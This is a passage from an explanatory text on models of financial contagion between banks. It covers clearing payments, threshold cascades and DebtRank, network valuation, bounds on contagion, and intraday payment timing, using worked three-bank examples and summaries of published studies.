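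No bank in the model has to sell assets in a hurry. B's outside assets count as 50 even if they are 20-year mortgages and its creditors want the money today. In the version with bankruptcy costs, a bank loses part of its assets' value when it defaults, but a bank trying to avoid default can still sell its assets at full price.

The model also leaves out renegotiation. When defaulting banks keep 90 percent of their assets, C fails because it is about half a unit short, and its creditors receive 89. If they agreed to forgive that half unit, they would receive about 99.5. Creditors often make such agreements when there are few of them and they have time to talk, but C's 80 of outside debt might be owed to thousands of depositors.

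Finally, nobody in the model withholds a payment. In the example without bankruptcy costs, C survives A's loss of 40 with 6 of capital left. But C might get nervous and keep the 20 it owes A until things calm down. A would then pay 50 instead of 70, B would pay 80 instead of 92, and C would receive 40 from B instead of 46, losing its remaining 6 of capital.

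## Calculating losses that spread before anyone defaults

A lender can lose money on a loan while the borrower is still paying on time. Several models calculate these early losses. For the same banks and the same shock, their results range from no contagion to total collapse, mostly because they differ in how far they reduce a loan's value when the borrower weakens.

### Why a loan loses value while the borrower still pays

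A loan is worth what the lender can expect to get back. Suppose a bank has lent 100 to another bank and would recover 40 if that bank defaulted. If the chance of default is 1 percent, the lender should expect to lose 0.6, so the loan is worth 99.4, leaving interest aside. The borrower then loses money on the mortgages it holds, and its chance of default rises to 3 percent. The loan is now worth 98.2. The borrower has not missed a payment, but the lender is 1.2 poorer, and the lender's own creditors face a slightly higher risk that it will default.

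Such losses were large in the 2008 crisis. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, estimated that roughly two-thirds of losses from counterparty credit risk came from revaluations of this kind, and only about a third from actual defaults (quoted in Barucca, Bardoscia and colleagues, 2016, *Network Valuation in Financial Systems*). Banks make these adjustments mainly on derivatives, though, so the estimate is weaker evidence about ordinary loans between banks.

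### Threshold cascades

In a threshold cascade, by contrast, losses spread only after a bank defaults. The best-known version is in Gai and Kapadia's 2010 Bank of England paper, *Contagion in Financial Networks*, which has the same title as Glasserman and Young's survey. Each bank in their model divides its interbank lending evenly among its borrowers and recovers nothing from a borrower that fails. Gai and Kapadia call a bank "vulnerable" if the failure of one borrower would make it fail too.

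A bank with capital of 4 and interbank loans of 20 is vulnerable if it has four borrowers, because each owes it 5. With six borrowers, each owes about 3.3, and the bank can survive any single failure. A large cascade needs many vulnerable banks that are linked to one another. This is possible when banks have a moderate number of links, since a failure cannot travel far if they have very few, and hardly any bank is vulnerable if they have so many that each loan is very small.

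Near the upper end of that range, Gai and Kapadia find the system "robust-yet-fragile". Cascades rarely start, but when one does, it can bring down almost every bank. The many links that protect a bank from one borrower's failure also make it more likely that several of its borrowers will fail in the same cascade.

Caccioli reports that researchers typically find little contagion when they apply threshold models to real banking systems. This is puzzling, given how much regulators worry when a bank is in trouble. The models may leave out most of the damage, because they count no loss to a bank's lenders until it defaults, even if it has already lost 90 percent of its capital.

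### How DebtRank works

DebtRank removes the threshold. Battiston, Puliga and colleagues introduced it in *DebtRank* (2012) as a measure of how much of the value in a network one bank's trouble could affect, and named it after PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them.

The calculation starts with each bank's distress, *h*, which is the fraction of its capital the bank has lost. It ranges from 0 for an unharmed bank to 1 for a bank that has defaulted.

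The analyst then calculates how strongly each borrower can affect each lender:

w_ij = min( 1 , x_ij / E_i )

Here x_ij is the amount bank *i* has lent to bank *j*, and E_i is bank *i*'s capital. If *i* has capital of 10 and has lent 4 to *j*, then *j*'s default would cost *i* 40 percent of its capital, so the impact is 0.4. If *i* has lent 60 instead, the impact is 1, because *i* cannot lose more than its capital.

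Distress then passes from borrowers to lenders in rounds:

h_i(t+1) = min( 1 , h_i(t) + Σ_j w_ij × h_j(t) )

The sum covers only the banks that first became distressed in the latest round. If *j* has just lost half its capital, *i*'s distress rises by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Each bank passes on distress only once, in the round after it first receives some. It can still receive more later, but it does not pass that on to its lenders.

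Battiston and colleagues adopted this rule to avoid counting the same damage many times, which could happen if distress kept circulating from A to B to C and back to A. Deleting such loops from the network would remove real debts, so they kept the loops and limited how often distress could travel around them.

When the rounds end, the analyst averages the banks' distress, giving more weight to banks with more interbank lending, and subtracts the distress at the start. The result is the DebtRank of the bank or banks that suffered the initial shock.

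### The 2012 study of emergency loans

Battiston and colleagues applied the method to banks that had borrowed from the US Federal Reserve's emergency programs during the financial crisis. The loan data, which the Federal Reserve had kept secret until Bloomberg News went to court for the records, covered 407 institutions over 1,004 days. Outstanding loans peaked at about $1.2 trillion in late 2008. The study focused on 22 institutions that had borrowed more than $5 billion each on average, including Citigroup, UBS and Goldman Sachs. Together they owed $804 billion at the peak.

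Early in the crisis, the default of one of these institutions would have affected an average of 8 percent of the value in the network. At the peak, the average was 52 percent, and many institutions could each have affected more than 70 percent, although none held more than about a tenth of the group's assets. Battiston and colleagues also tested a loss of 10 percent of capital at every institution at once. It grew into a total loss of 22 to 65 percent, depending on the date. They concluded that regulators should worry about banks that are "too central to fail" as well as those that are too big.

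These figures depend on links that Battiston and colleagues had to guess. The emergency loans ran from the Federal Reserve to each bank, so they don't show what the banks owed each other. The study instead used the shares that the institutions owned in one another at the end of 2007. It scaled these shareholdings so that the largest impact on any institution was 0.2, meaning that it could survive at least four defaults among the others. The 0.2 came from Brazil, the only country with a published figure for the average loan between banks relative to the lender's capital.

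Battiston and colleagues then increased the impacts as the institutions' stock market values fell. They claim that DebtRank rose well before the peak of the crisis and might serve as an early warning, but they acknowledge in a supplement that their measures follow market values "by construction". A regulator could have seen the same decline by looking at share prices. Battiston and colleagues used the loan data to help choose the 22 institutions, but the loans themselves do not enter the DebtRank calculation. They caution that the study is a demonstration of what a regulator with the real exposures could do.

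### Letting distress circulate

The rule that each bank passes on distress only once can miss most of the damage. A bank might receive a tiny loss first and a huge one later, and only the tiny one would reach its lenders. Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2015), in *DebtRank*, revised the method to fix this. They assume that when a borrower loses some percentage of its remaining capital, its lenders mark down their loans to it by the same percentage. From this and the balance sheet they derive

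h_i(t+1) = min( 1 , h_i(t) + Σ_j (x_ij / E_i) × [ h_j(t) − h_j(t−1) ] )

The term in square brackets is the new distress at bank *j* since the previous round. A bank can pass on losses as often as it receives them, but it passes each loss to its lenders only once, which avoids the double counting. The revision also removes the cap of 1 on each impact.

Whether a small loss dies out or grows depends on the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of exposures divided by capital, which is the factor by which each round's new losses eventually grow or shrink. If it is below 1, each round eventually adds less than the one before, and total losses level off. If it is above 1, Bardoscia and colleagues show that at least one bank will default, however small the initial shock. The defaulted bank then drops out of the matrix, so the remaining banks may be stable even though the original system was not.

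Bardoscia and colleagues applied this to 183 European banks, with loans reconstructed from each bank's totals. They assumed that every bank lost 0.5 percent of its outside assets. Contagion multiplied the initial loss by about six during the crisis and about three in calmer years. The losses were 1.3 to 1.7 times those under the 2012 rule. The banks that could do the most harm were also the most vulnerable to harm from others.

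The revised rule never gives smaller losses than the original, and the two give the same losses when distress can reach each bank by only one path. *What is the Minimal Systemic Risk in Financial Exposure Networks?* (2019) uses the original rule and reports that it was still more widely used than the corrected one.

### One small loss, three results

The three-bank network from the previous section shows how much the models can differ. Each bank has capital of 10. B has lent 60 to A, C has lent 50 to B, and A has lent 20 to C. This time A loses only 1 on its mortgages.

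| Model | Distress at A | Distress at B | Distress at C | Total capital lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing payments | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| DebtRank, 2012 rule | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4 |
| DebtRank, 2015 rule | 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 |

With clearing payments, A has 109 and owes 100. It pays in full, and the loss stops with its owners.

Under the 2012 rule, the loans are 6, 5 and 2 times the lenders' capital, so the cap reduces all three impacts to 1. A's distress of 0.1 therefore passes in full to B, then to C, then back to A, which brings A to 0.2. A has already passed on distress once, so the calculation stops. A's DebtRank for this shock is 0.1.

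Under the 2015 rule, B marks down its loan of 60 to A by 10 percent and loses 6, which is 60 percent of its capital. C therefore marks down its loan of 50 to B by 60 percent. This would cost C 30, three times its capital, so C is wiped out. A then writes off the 20 it lent to C and fails too, and B writes off the rest of its loan to A.

A loss that goes once around the ring grows by a factor of 6 × 5 × 2 = 60. The largest eigenvalue is the cube root of 60, or about 3.9 per step, far above the limit of 1. Each bank would need capital of more than 39, instead of 10, to bring the eigenvalue below 1.

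The missing cap accounts for most of the gap between the two versions of DebtRank. If the analyst removes the cap but still lets each bank pass on distress only once, A and C lose everything and B loses 6, for a total of 26. In a network where no bank has lent more than its own capital to any single borrower, the cap would make no difference, and any gap would come from letting banks pass on distress more than once.

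The gap between clearing payments and the 2015 rule has a different cause. Under the 2015 rule, each lender records a loss on its loan while the borrower still records the debt in full. After A's loss, the banks still have outside assets worth 199 and owe outsiders only 170. If everyone waited, every debt would be repaid and the owners would keep 29, but the 2015 rule erases that 29. The last row of the table therefore shows losses in what the banks' claims appear to be worth today. These losses become permanent only if someone acts on them, for example if a supervisor closes the banks or their creditors refuse to renew loans.

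### One framework for all of these models

Barucca and colleagues showed that these models are versions of the same calculation. In their network valuation framework, a loan is worth its face value times a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the borrower's capital. The capital of bank *i* is then

E_i = A_i(ext) − L_i(ext) + Σ_j x_ij × V(E_j) − L_i(int)

V is the valuation function, and the other terms are the balance sheet items from earlier sections. The calculation is circular because each bank's capital depends on its borrowers' capital, so the analyst starts with every loan at face value and recalculates until the values stop changing.

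The analyst only has to choose V to get a particular model. The table gives the value of a claim of 100 on a bank that started with capital of 10 and owes 100 in total.

| Model | Borrower's capital has fallen to 9 | Borrower's capital has fallen to 1 | Borrower is 30 short of what it owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold cascade with nothing recovered | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Threshold cascade with a fixed loss of 60 percent | 100 | 100 | 40 |
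| Clearing payments | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| DebtRank, 2015 rule | 90 | 10 | 0 |

Barucca and colleagues proved that the framework covers the 2015 version of DebtRank. *Systemic Greeks* (2018) says it also covers the 2012 version, but that version does not fit the same formula, because a loan's value under it depends on when the borrower's losses arrived as well as on how much capital the borrower has left.

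Starting from face value gives the highest consistent set of values, as it did for clearing payments, but there may be others. Under the 2015 rule, the three banks have a second solution even if A loses nothing. If every lender treats its loan as worthless, every bank's capital is gone, and the rule then makes the loans worthless.

The framework also allows a method between clearing payments and DebtRank. Lenders can value a loan before it falls due by estimating how likely the borrower is to default by the due date and how much it would still pay if it did. As the due date approaches, this valuation turns into the clearing calculation. Barucca and colleagues tested the method on a ring of three small banks. For mild shocks, it gave larger network losses than clearing did, because lenders allowed for the chance that conditions would get worse. For severe shocks, it gave smaller losses, because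 the borrowers might still recover.

### What the proportional rule assumes

Barucca and colleagues use the framework to show that the proportional markdown in the 2015 rule corresponds to a uniform distribution of later shocks. In the example, A has capital of 9 left. If its further losses before the loan falls due are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, the chance that they exceed 9 is 10 percent. A markdown of 10 percent is then correct, provided lenders get nothing back if A defaults.

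But in the worst of these cases A would be only 1 short, and could still pay 99 percent of its debts. Assuming that C repays A, the expected loss on a claim on A across all the cases is 0.05 percent. Even if default destroyed a tenth of A's assets, the expected loss would be about 1 percent. The 10 percent markdown is much too large as an estimate of what A's creditors will eventually lose. It could still be realistic if creditors expected to wait years for their money, or if they panicked.

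Bardoscia, Caccioli and colleagues (2015), in *Distress propagation in complex networks*, describe the threshold rule and the proportional rule as two extremes and propose a range of rules between them. A borrower's chance of default becomes

p = h × e^(α(h − 1))

When α is 0, this is the proportional rule. As α grows, small losses matter less and less, until only a default counts. On data for 183 European banks, the model had the banks losing almost all their capital at low values of α, and almost none at high values if the shock was small.

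The three-bank network is just as sensitive to α. With α = 2, B's first markdown of its loan to A is 1.7 percent, and A's loss of 1 still destroys all three banks. With α = 3, the first markdown is 0.7 percent, and the total loss is about 1.5. Whether the network suffers a minor loss or collapses completely depends on how lenders treat small changes in a borrower's capital, which is very hard to observe. Bardoscia and colleagues leave estimating α to regulators and practitioners.

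### Whether repricing counts as behavior

The proportional rule brings some behavior into the model, because a markdown is a reaction to bad news. But it is a response rule, meaning that the analyst writes the reaction in advance. Every lender follows it in every crisis, no matter how well the lender knows the borrower. In the model, lenders also learn immediately about losses that a real bank might not publish for months.

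In the model, a lender marks down a loan and does nothing else. A real lender might ask for its money back, charge more to renew the loan or demand collateral, as AIG's customers did in 2008. A larger markdown cannot represent these demands, because it hurts the lender, while a demand for cash hurts the borrower. Caccioli draws the same distinction between solvency contagion, which runs from borrower to lender, and liquidity contagion, which runs from lender to borrower. Markdowns also spread only along existing loans, so in the model A's losses cannot reach a bank that no chain of loans connects to A, even if investors think the two banks are alike.

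Lenders also probably don't react to every small loss. In a 2008 draft of their paper, Gai and Kapadia argued that banks in developed countries are normally so robust that tiny changes in their chance of default don't affect anyone's willingness to lend to them. If so, the proportional rule exaggerates contagion in calm periods. It may be more accurate in a panic, when lenders do react to minor bad news, but then they are also likely to withdraw money.

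The Basel Committee's estimate supports the idea that revaluations matter, but it does not show how much a loan should fall in value when a borrower loses a tenth of its capital. Nor do the European studies, because their multiples of three and six follow from the proportional rule and the reconstructed loans. *The decline of solvency contagion risk*, a Bank of England paper by Bardoscia, Barucca and colleagues (2017), gives stronger evidence on the size of these losses, using the actual exposures between British banks. In its model, creditors revalue loans as borrowers' default probabilities change. The risk from this kind of contagion fell sharply after the crisis and was negligible by 2015.

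That result covers one country while its banks were recovering, and a model still determines how far each loan falls in value. Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson (2021), in *Solvency distress contagion risk*, found that sparse, uneven networks like those of real banks are especially prone to contagion from distress. Comparing the markdown with market prices would test it more directly. When a bank reports a loss, the price of insurance against its default changes within hours, and an analyst could check whether the change is even roughly proportional to the capital lost.

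## Judging how much the network itself explains

When a model produces three failures after one shock, the links between banks may explain all of them or none. To find out, Glasserman and Young compare the network with a version that has no links in *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?* (2013). They delete every debt between banks, then keep each bank's capital the same by giving it an imaginary safe asset or an imaginary debt outside the network. They then apply the same shocks to both versions.

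An analyst can do the same with the three-bank ring from earlier sections, in which A loses 40 on its mortgages, and can also switch bankruptcy costs on and off:

| | Links removed | Links kept |
|---|---|---|
| No bankruptcy costs | A fails, total loss 40 | A and B fail, total loss 40 |
| Bankruptcy costs of 10 percent | A fails, total loss 45 | All three fail, total loss about 65 |

The links alone make B fail but add nothing to the total loss. Bankruptcy costs alone add 5. Together they add about 25, so most of the extra loss comes from the combination. An analyst who attributed all 25 to the network would overlook an assumption about bankruptcy.

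### When one bank cannot bring down others

Glasserman and Young also show how to rule out some cascades without knowing who owes whom. Suppose bank *i* loses all its outside assets. Its own capital absorbs part of the loss, and its creditors bear the rest, but only some of those creditors are other financial institutions. For a whole group of institutions to fail, the losses that reach them must use up all their capital. Bank *i* therefore cannot bring down the whole group if

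Σ_j E_j > β_i × (A_i(ext) − E_i)

The sum is the combined capital of the group, and β_i is the share of bank *i*'s debts owed to other financial institutions. Glasserman and Young call the right-hand side the bank's contagion index. The index also equals capital × β_i × (leverage − 1), where leverage is outside assets divided by capital. The most dangerous banks are therefore large and highly leveraged, and borrow heavily from other institutions.

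In their example, a central bank has outside assets of 150 and capital of 10. It owes 100 to outsiders and 10 to each of four small banks, which have capital of 5 each. Its β is 40/140, so its contagion index is 40. The small banks' combined capital is only 20, so the condition does not protect them. If the central bank loses 80, it can pay half of what it owes, and each small bank loses all its capital. Any larger loss makes all four fail. If their combined capital were more than 40, at least one would survive even if the central bank lost everything.

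The condition is conservative. In the three-bank ring, the same reasoning shows only that A must lose at least 43 for B and C both to fail. A would actually have to lose more than 60, because B's outside creditors absorb some of the losses before they reach C.

### Whether contagion is the likelier explanation

Even when contagion is possible, it may be an unlikely reason for a group of banks to fail. Glasserman and Young call contagion "weak" if the banks are more likely to fail from separate losses on their own assets than from another bank's failure.

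In their example, if each bank is equally likely to lose any fraction of its outside assets, the chance that the bank at the center of the network loses more than 80 is 47 percent, and the chance that all five banks independently lose more than their own capital is 61 percent. The gap widens when large losses are made rarer, as they are for real banks. With a distribution close to the one behind international capital rules, separate losses are more than 200 times as likely as contagion to bring down all five banks.

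Banks often hold similar assets, which makes simultaneous direct failures even more likely. Contagion from a single bank can be more likely than simultaneous direct failures if extreme losses are fairly common and hit banks independently, since one huge loss may then be more likely than several moderate ones.

Glasserman and Young applied their method to the 50 largest banks in the 2011 European stress test. On average, these banks had outside assets of about 25 times their capital and owed about 15 percent of their debts to other financial institutions. A typical bank could not bring down a group with more than 3.2 times its own capital. When Glasserman and Young tested whether each of the five largest banks could bring down various pairs of others, contagion was weak unless the pair was near the bottom of the list.

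They had to guess how much each bank owed other institutions, and assumed it was the same as what those institutions owed the bank. The guess matters little for the largest banks. They estimated that BNP Paribas owed 4.6 percent of its debts to other institutions, but contagion from BNP to Deutsche Bank and HSBC would remain weak until that share reached at least 86 percent.

A second bound limits how much the links can add to expected losses:

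expected losses with links / expected losses without links ≤ 1 + δ / (1 − β_max)

Here δ is the highest chance that any bank fails from its own losses, and β_max is the largest β of any bank. Among European banks, Dexia had the largest β, at 43 percent. If δ is 1 percent, the links add at most 1.75 percent to expected losses, or 4.2 percent if bankruptcy costs are fairly high.

This is an average over good and bad times, so it can hide a severe crisis. If all the extra losses fell in the worst 1 percent of cases, they could average 1.75 times the normal expected loss in those cases, on top of the shock itself.

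Glasserman and Young argue that missed payments alone rarely do much damage, but that large network losses can occur when another mechanism is involved, such as fire sales, lenders withdrawing credit or a loss of confidence.

### Why dense links absorb small shocks and spread large ones

These bounds hold for any pattern of links, so they cannot show which pattern is safest. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, find that it depends on the size of the shock. In their basic model, all banks are the same size and one of them suffers a loss. Outside creditors such as depositors come first, and other banks share what is left. If the debts between banks are large enough, the safest pattern changes when the loss exceeds

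number of banks × spare cash per bank

Spare cash is what a bank normally has left after paying its outside creditors, not counting payments to and from other banks.

Suppose each of four banks has 60 in cash, has lent 60 to the others and borrowed 60 from them, and owes 50 to depositors. Each has 10 to spare, so the threshold is 40. The table shows what happens when one bank loses 35 or 50:

| Who lends to whom | Failures after a loss of 35 | Failures after a loss of 50 | Depositors' loss after a loss of 35 | Depositors' loss after a loss of 50 |
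|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every bank lends equally to the others (complete network) | 1 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Each bank lends only to the next (ring) | 3 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| The banks form two separate pairs | 2 | 2 | 15 | 30 |

After a loss of 35, the first bank is 25 short. In the complete network, its three creditors lose about 8 each and survive. In the ring, one creditor bears the whole 25 and fails. It passes on a loss of 15 to the next bank, which also fails, and the last bank loses 5 and survives.

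A loss of 50 exceeds the spare cash of all four banks together. The complete network spreads the loss to every bank, and all four fail. All four also fail in the ring. With separate pairs, two banks survive because they have no claims on the other pair, but depositors at the bank that suffered the loss bear much more of it.

Acemoglu and colleagues describe the healthy banks' spare cash and the failing bank's outside creditors as two "shock absorbers". Dense networks make the most of the spare cash, while networks divided into weakly connected groups make more use of the outside creditors. They judge networks by the number of failures because a bank that fails in their model must abandon a valuable long-term project. A supervisor concerned mainly with depositors might prefer the complete network after either loss.

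The threshold falls when several banks suffer losses at once. In the example, it drops from 40 to 20 per bank if two banks are hit. A common shock can therefore make a dense network dangerous instead of safe, even if each bank's loss is moderate.

Putting depositors first makes contagion more severe in this model than in Glasserman and Young's, where all creditors share losses equally. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that equal sharing in effect limits how large the shock can be. Glasserman and Young object that banks and outsiders often hold the same kind of debt, so ranking creditors by type is hard to justify. German supervisors told Upper that some claims between banks rank below deposits and others do not, so an analyst needs to check the law and contracts in the country concerned.

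Behavior can also change which pattern of links is safest. In the model in *Default cascades* (Battiston, Delli Gatti and colleagues, 2012), short-term lenders run on a weak bank once more than a certain number of its borrowers have defaulted. Lending to more borrowers makes each default less costly, but it also raises the chance that enough of them default to set off a run. For banks of middling strength, adding links helps at first and then does harm.

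### Simulations with real balance sheets

Simulations of actual banking systems can show how often contagion matters. Elsinger, Lehar and Summer used data on every bank in Austria for *Risk Assessment for Banking Systems* (2006). They generated many random scenarios for market prices and borrowers' defaults, worked out what each scenario did to each bank's capital, and calculated which banks could still pay each other. The model, which Elsinger and colleagues had presented in a 2002 working paper, distinguishes banks that fail because of their own losses from those that fail only because other banks do.

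Elsinger and colleagues found that the main danger was that Austrian banks held similar assets, so the same events hurt many of them together. Contagion was rare, although it could occasionally destroy a large part of the banking system. Upper points out that they estimated the missing loans with a form of maximum entropy, which tends to make contagion look less likely. Upper also reviews a study of Sweden that found contagion in about half the cases in which one of the four largest banks failed and creditors lost 40 percent.

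In the Austrian simulations, contagion was much more likely when a common shock had already weakened the banks. A study that starts with one bank failing while the rest are healthy therefore tests the links under unusually favorable conditions.

Most of the studies in Upper's survey do that. In the worst cases, contagion destroyed banks with 20 percent of the system's assets in Belgium and 16 percent in both Italy and Britain, while an earlier study of Sweden and studies of Hungary and Switzerland found little contagion. In one Dutch simulation the figure was about three quarters, but the "bank" that failed represented all European banks outside the Netherlands combined.

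Upper considers the focus on single failures one of two major shortcomings of this research. The other is that the simulated banks do not react.

### A test from power grids

Some analysts skip the payment calculation and judge vulnerability from the map alone, for example by counting each node's links. Engineers have tested similar shortcuts on power grids. In *Do topological models provide good information about vulnerability in electric power networks?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) simulated random failures and deliberate attacks in 40 areas of the eastern North American grid. They took two measures from the map alone, the average number of steps between points on the grid and the extent to which failures cut points off from each other, and compared them with the size of the blackouts in a model of cascading failures.

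According to Power Magazine, the map measures gave "dramatically different and less-accurate results" than the blackout model, which followed the physical laws of electric current. When a power line fails, its current immediately shifts to other lines and may overload some, including distant ones. A map does not show how much current each line carries or how much more it can take.

An article from the University of Vermont describes how such a map can be badly misleading. In it, Blumsack rejects as "a bunch of hooey" another group's conclusion that an attacker could do the most harm by targeting the smallest parts of the US grid, such as a neighborhood substation.

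Hines and colleagues used simulated blackouts as their standard, so their comparison does not show how well either method predicts real ones. It is also weaker evidence against clearing calculations than against measures based only on the map, because clearing calculations include the size of each debt and the rules for paying it.

Measures based on a network's map have a weak record in finance too. In their 2016 survey, Glasserman and Young found no compelling evidence linking the usual network measures to financial stability. Acemoglu and colleagues warn that popular measures of how central a bank is may identify the wrong banks, because a bank's creditors lose nothing until its capital is gone. A clearing calculation can account for this, but no laws describe how frightened lenders behave the way the laws of electricity describe current.

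### When fixed links are good enough

If a bank fails suddenly, others may have no time to change their positions. Upper gives the example of Barings, a British bank that collapsed because of losses that one trader in Singapore had hidden. For the first few hours after such a failure, a map of existing debts is a reasonable approximation, since most lenders cannot demand early repayment. Even then, banks can delay payments or refuse new overnight loans, and automated systems can do so within minutes.

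Simulations with fixed links can also help supervisors decide which banks to watch. One Mexican study found that some small banks could bring down other banks, though not large ones, and Upper thinks supervisors had probably overlooked this risk. Toivanen (2009), in *Financial Interlinkages and Risk of Contagion in the Finnish Interbank Market*, reports that a simulation of Finland's banking crisis in the early 1990s identified the most troubled banks and those that defaulted. This is encouraging, but Toivanen already knew how the crisis had turned out. A stricter test would check whether the simulation did better than a list of the banks with the least capital.

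The links may even indicate where people will react first. Upper cites research finding that after an Indian cooperative bank failed, depositors withdrew more money from banks with larger exposures to it. A map of those exposures would have helped predict the withdrawals, but a model that counted only losses on loans would have left them out.

Finally, results with fixed links provide a baseline for measuring the effect of responses. If the analyst adds a response and keeps the debts and the shock the same, any change in the result comes from that response. The economist Craig Furfine's study of overnight lending between American banks, which Upper reviews, comes close to this comparison. Furfine found little contagion from defaults on these loans. But when the largest lender stopped lending and other banks could borrow only from their usual partners, as many as 50 institutions ended up short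 by more than a tenth of what they had borrowed that day. Upper considers this figure too high because Furfine could not account for the banks' cash or the securities they could have borrowed against.

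## Letting payments fall due over time

The clearing calculation settles every debt at the same moment. In reality, some debts fall due within hours and others in years, and a bank's incoming cash may not arrive when its debts are due. Settling everything at once can therefore hide a shortage. Suppose a bank has 10 in cash, owes 20 today and will collect 30 next month. It is 10 short today, but a single settlement counts all 40 against the 20 it owes, so the bank looks healthy.

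Models that settle all payments at once also leave out the advantage of an early due date. A creditor whose loan falls due in the morning may be repaid in full by a bank that has nothing left by the evening. Yet researchers studying interbank lending largely ignore differences in when loans fall due, partly for lack of data, as Van Soom, van den Heuvel and colleagues (2019) point out in *Loan maturity aggregation in interbank lending networks obscures mesoscale structure*.

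### How banks pay each other during the day

Banks send each other large payments through their accounts at the central bank. Many countries use real-time gross settlement, in which each payment goes through on its own and in full as soon as the sender has the money, and is then final. The main alternative is netting, in which banks add up the day's payments and settle only the differences at the end. Bech and Soramäki (2001) explain in *Gridlock Resolution in Payment Systems* that real-time settlement removes the risk that a bank will fail while others are still waiting for the day's settlement, but requires more cash.

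In most of these systems, banks make payments mainly with money that other banks have just sent them, so a bank can start the day with less cash than it will pay out. But one bank's delay can then leave others short. Cash is costly to raise, so each bank has a reason to wait for incoming payments before sending its own. If several banks wait for one another, they can end up in gridlock, where no payment can go first even though all of them could go through together.

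Bech and Soramäki illustrate this with three banks, here called X, Y and Z. X must send 15 to Y, Y must send 20 to Z, and Z must send 25 to X.

| | Cash at X | Cash at Y | Cash at Z | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No queue | 15 | 5 | 10 | X pays, then Y, then Z |
| Gridlock | 10 | 10 | 10 | Nobody can pay first, but all three could pay at once |
| Deadlock | 10 | 0 | 10 | Y would be 5 short even if all three paid at once |

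The banks hold a total of 30 in cash in each of the first two cases. The central bank can end the gridlock by settling the three payments simultaneously. It could also lend 5 to X for a few minutes, which X would repay as soon as Z's payment arrived. In the deadlock, Y cannot pay in full unless someone provides more money.

Because the clearing calculation settles all payments simultaneously, it gives the same result for the first two cases: everyone pays in full. Only the deadlock would appear in the results, as a shortfall of 5 at Y.

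Bech and Soramäki reran three months of Danish payments from late 1999 in a simulator to see how much cash real-time settlement needs. Banks needed cash equal to 10.7 percent of the day's turnover on average if all payments waited until the end of the day, and 37.2 percent if every payment settled immediately. The figures for Finland were 4.3 and 27.4 percent. With only the lower amount of cash, the Danish system spent more than 60 percent of the day in gridlock.

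Denmark's central bank adopted an algorithm to prevent this. It searches the queue for the largest set of payments that can settle at once without taking any bank past its overdraft limit or changing the order in which a bank wants its payments settled. The algorithm removes gridlocks but not deadlocks. Gridlock was not a major problem in Denmark on normal days, when nearly 80 percent of payments settled by noon. But Bech and Soramäki expected the algorithm to be useful in a crisis, when cash is scarce.

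### Carrying cash and debts forward

An analyst can bring time into the calculation of defaults by repeating it at each due date. Banerjee and colleagues do this for periods such as the morning, midday and the close of business. Cash left over from one period remains available in the next. Unpaid debts roll over and join the newly due ones, and the bank shares its money among all of them in proportion. In period *t*, bank *i* therefore pays

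p_i(t) = min( L_i(t) + u_i(t−1) , m_i(t−1) + y_i(t) + Σ_j s_ji(t) × p_j(t) )

L_i(t) is the debt that bank *i* has falling due in this period, and u_i(t−1) is its unpaid debt from earlier periods. m_i(t−1) is the cash it had left over from the last period, and y_i(t) is the outside cash it receives in this one. s_ji(t) is the share of everything bank *j* currently owes, old and new, that it owes to bank *i*. As in the single settlement, a bank pays the smaller of what it owes and what it has.

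In this model, a bank that cannot pay at midday is late but does not default unless it still has unpaid debts at the end of the day. That is reasonable for a single day, since a bankruptcy court would be unlikely to settle a bank's affairs in a few hours. The payments are again unique if every bank owes something to outsiders in each period, and the analyst can find them by running the fictitious default algorithm once per period.

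### The same debts in a different order

In the three-bank network from earlier sections, A has lost 40 on its mortgages and has outside assets of 50. Suppose this 50 is cash that arrives in the morning, while all other cash arrives in the afternoon. A owes 60 to B and 40 to outsiders. The due times of these two debts vary, while all other debts fall due in the afternoon.

If the debt to B is due in the morning, A pays B all 50 that it has and still owes B 10. In the afternoon A also owes 40 to outsiders, and it receives 20 from C. B's claim is now a fifth of what A owes, so B gets 4 of the 20 and outsiders get 16. B has now received 54, which together with its own 50 is enough to pay its debts of 100, so only A defaults.

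If A's payments to the outsiders are due first, A pays them their 40 in the morning and carries 10 forward. In the afternoon it adds the 20 from C and pays B 30. B then has 80 and defaults. C receives 40 instead of 50, which leaves it with the 100 it owes and no capital.

| When A's debts fall due | B receives from A | Banks that default | C's remaining capital | Owners' loss | Outsiders' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
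| B in the morning, outsiders in the afternoon | 54 | A | 10 | 16 | 24 |
| Half of each debt in the morning, half in the afternoon | 42 | A and B | 6 | 24 | 16 |
| Outsiders in the morning, B in the afternoon | 30 | A and B | 0 | 30 | 10 |

The total loss is 40 in every row, so the schedule only changes who bears it. An early due date works much like a higher rank among creditors, even though no law or contract grants that rank. It is weaker than true priority because B has to share A's afternoon money with outsiders. If B had a legal right to come first, it would get its full 60.

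In the last row, any bankruptcy cost at B would make C default too. All three banks would also fail if B's outside cash and its debt to outsiders both moved to the morning, because B would pay the outsiders in full and have less left for C.

Banerjee and colleagues show that some outcomes are the same under any payment schedule. A bank that would fail even if everyone else paid in full always defaults, and a bank that could pay its debts even if nobody paid it always survives. The order of payments can matter for the banks in between, which in this example are B and C. They also construct a network of four banks, three of which default when all debts are settled at once. Rearranging the due dates can reduce the number of defaults to one or raise it to four.

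They then fixed the due dates and varied when outside cash arrived, keeping each bank's total for the day the same. Over 10,000 simulated days, outsiders received between 8.12 and 10.20 of the 12 they were due, compared with 9.38 in a single settlement. One of the three banks that default in the single settlement defaulted on only 3.6 percent of the simulated days. A stress test with one settlement date can therefore be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. The network is invented, so these ranges do not indicate how large the error would be for real banks.

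### Continuous time

Dividing the day into ever shorter periods leads to a continuous model, in which cash arrives and debts fall due at every instant. Banerjee and colleagues write a differential equation for each bank's position and allow cash to fluctuate randomly.

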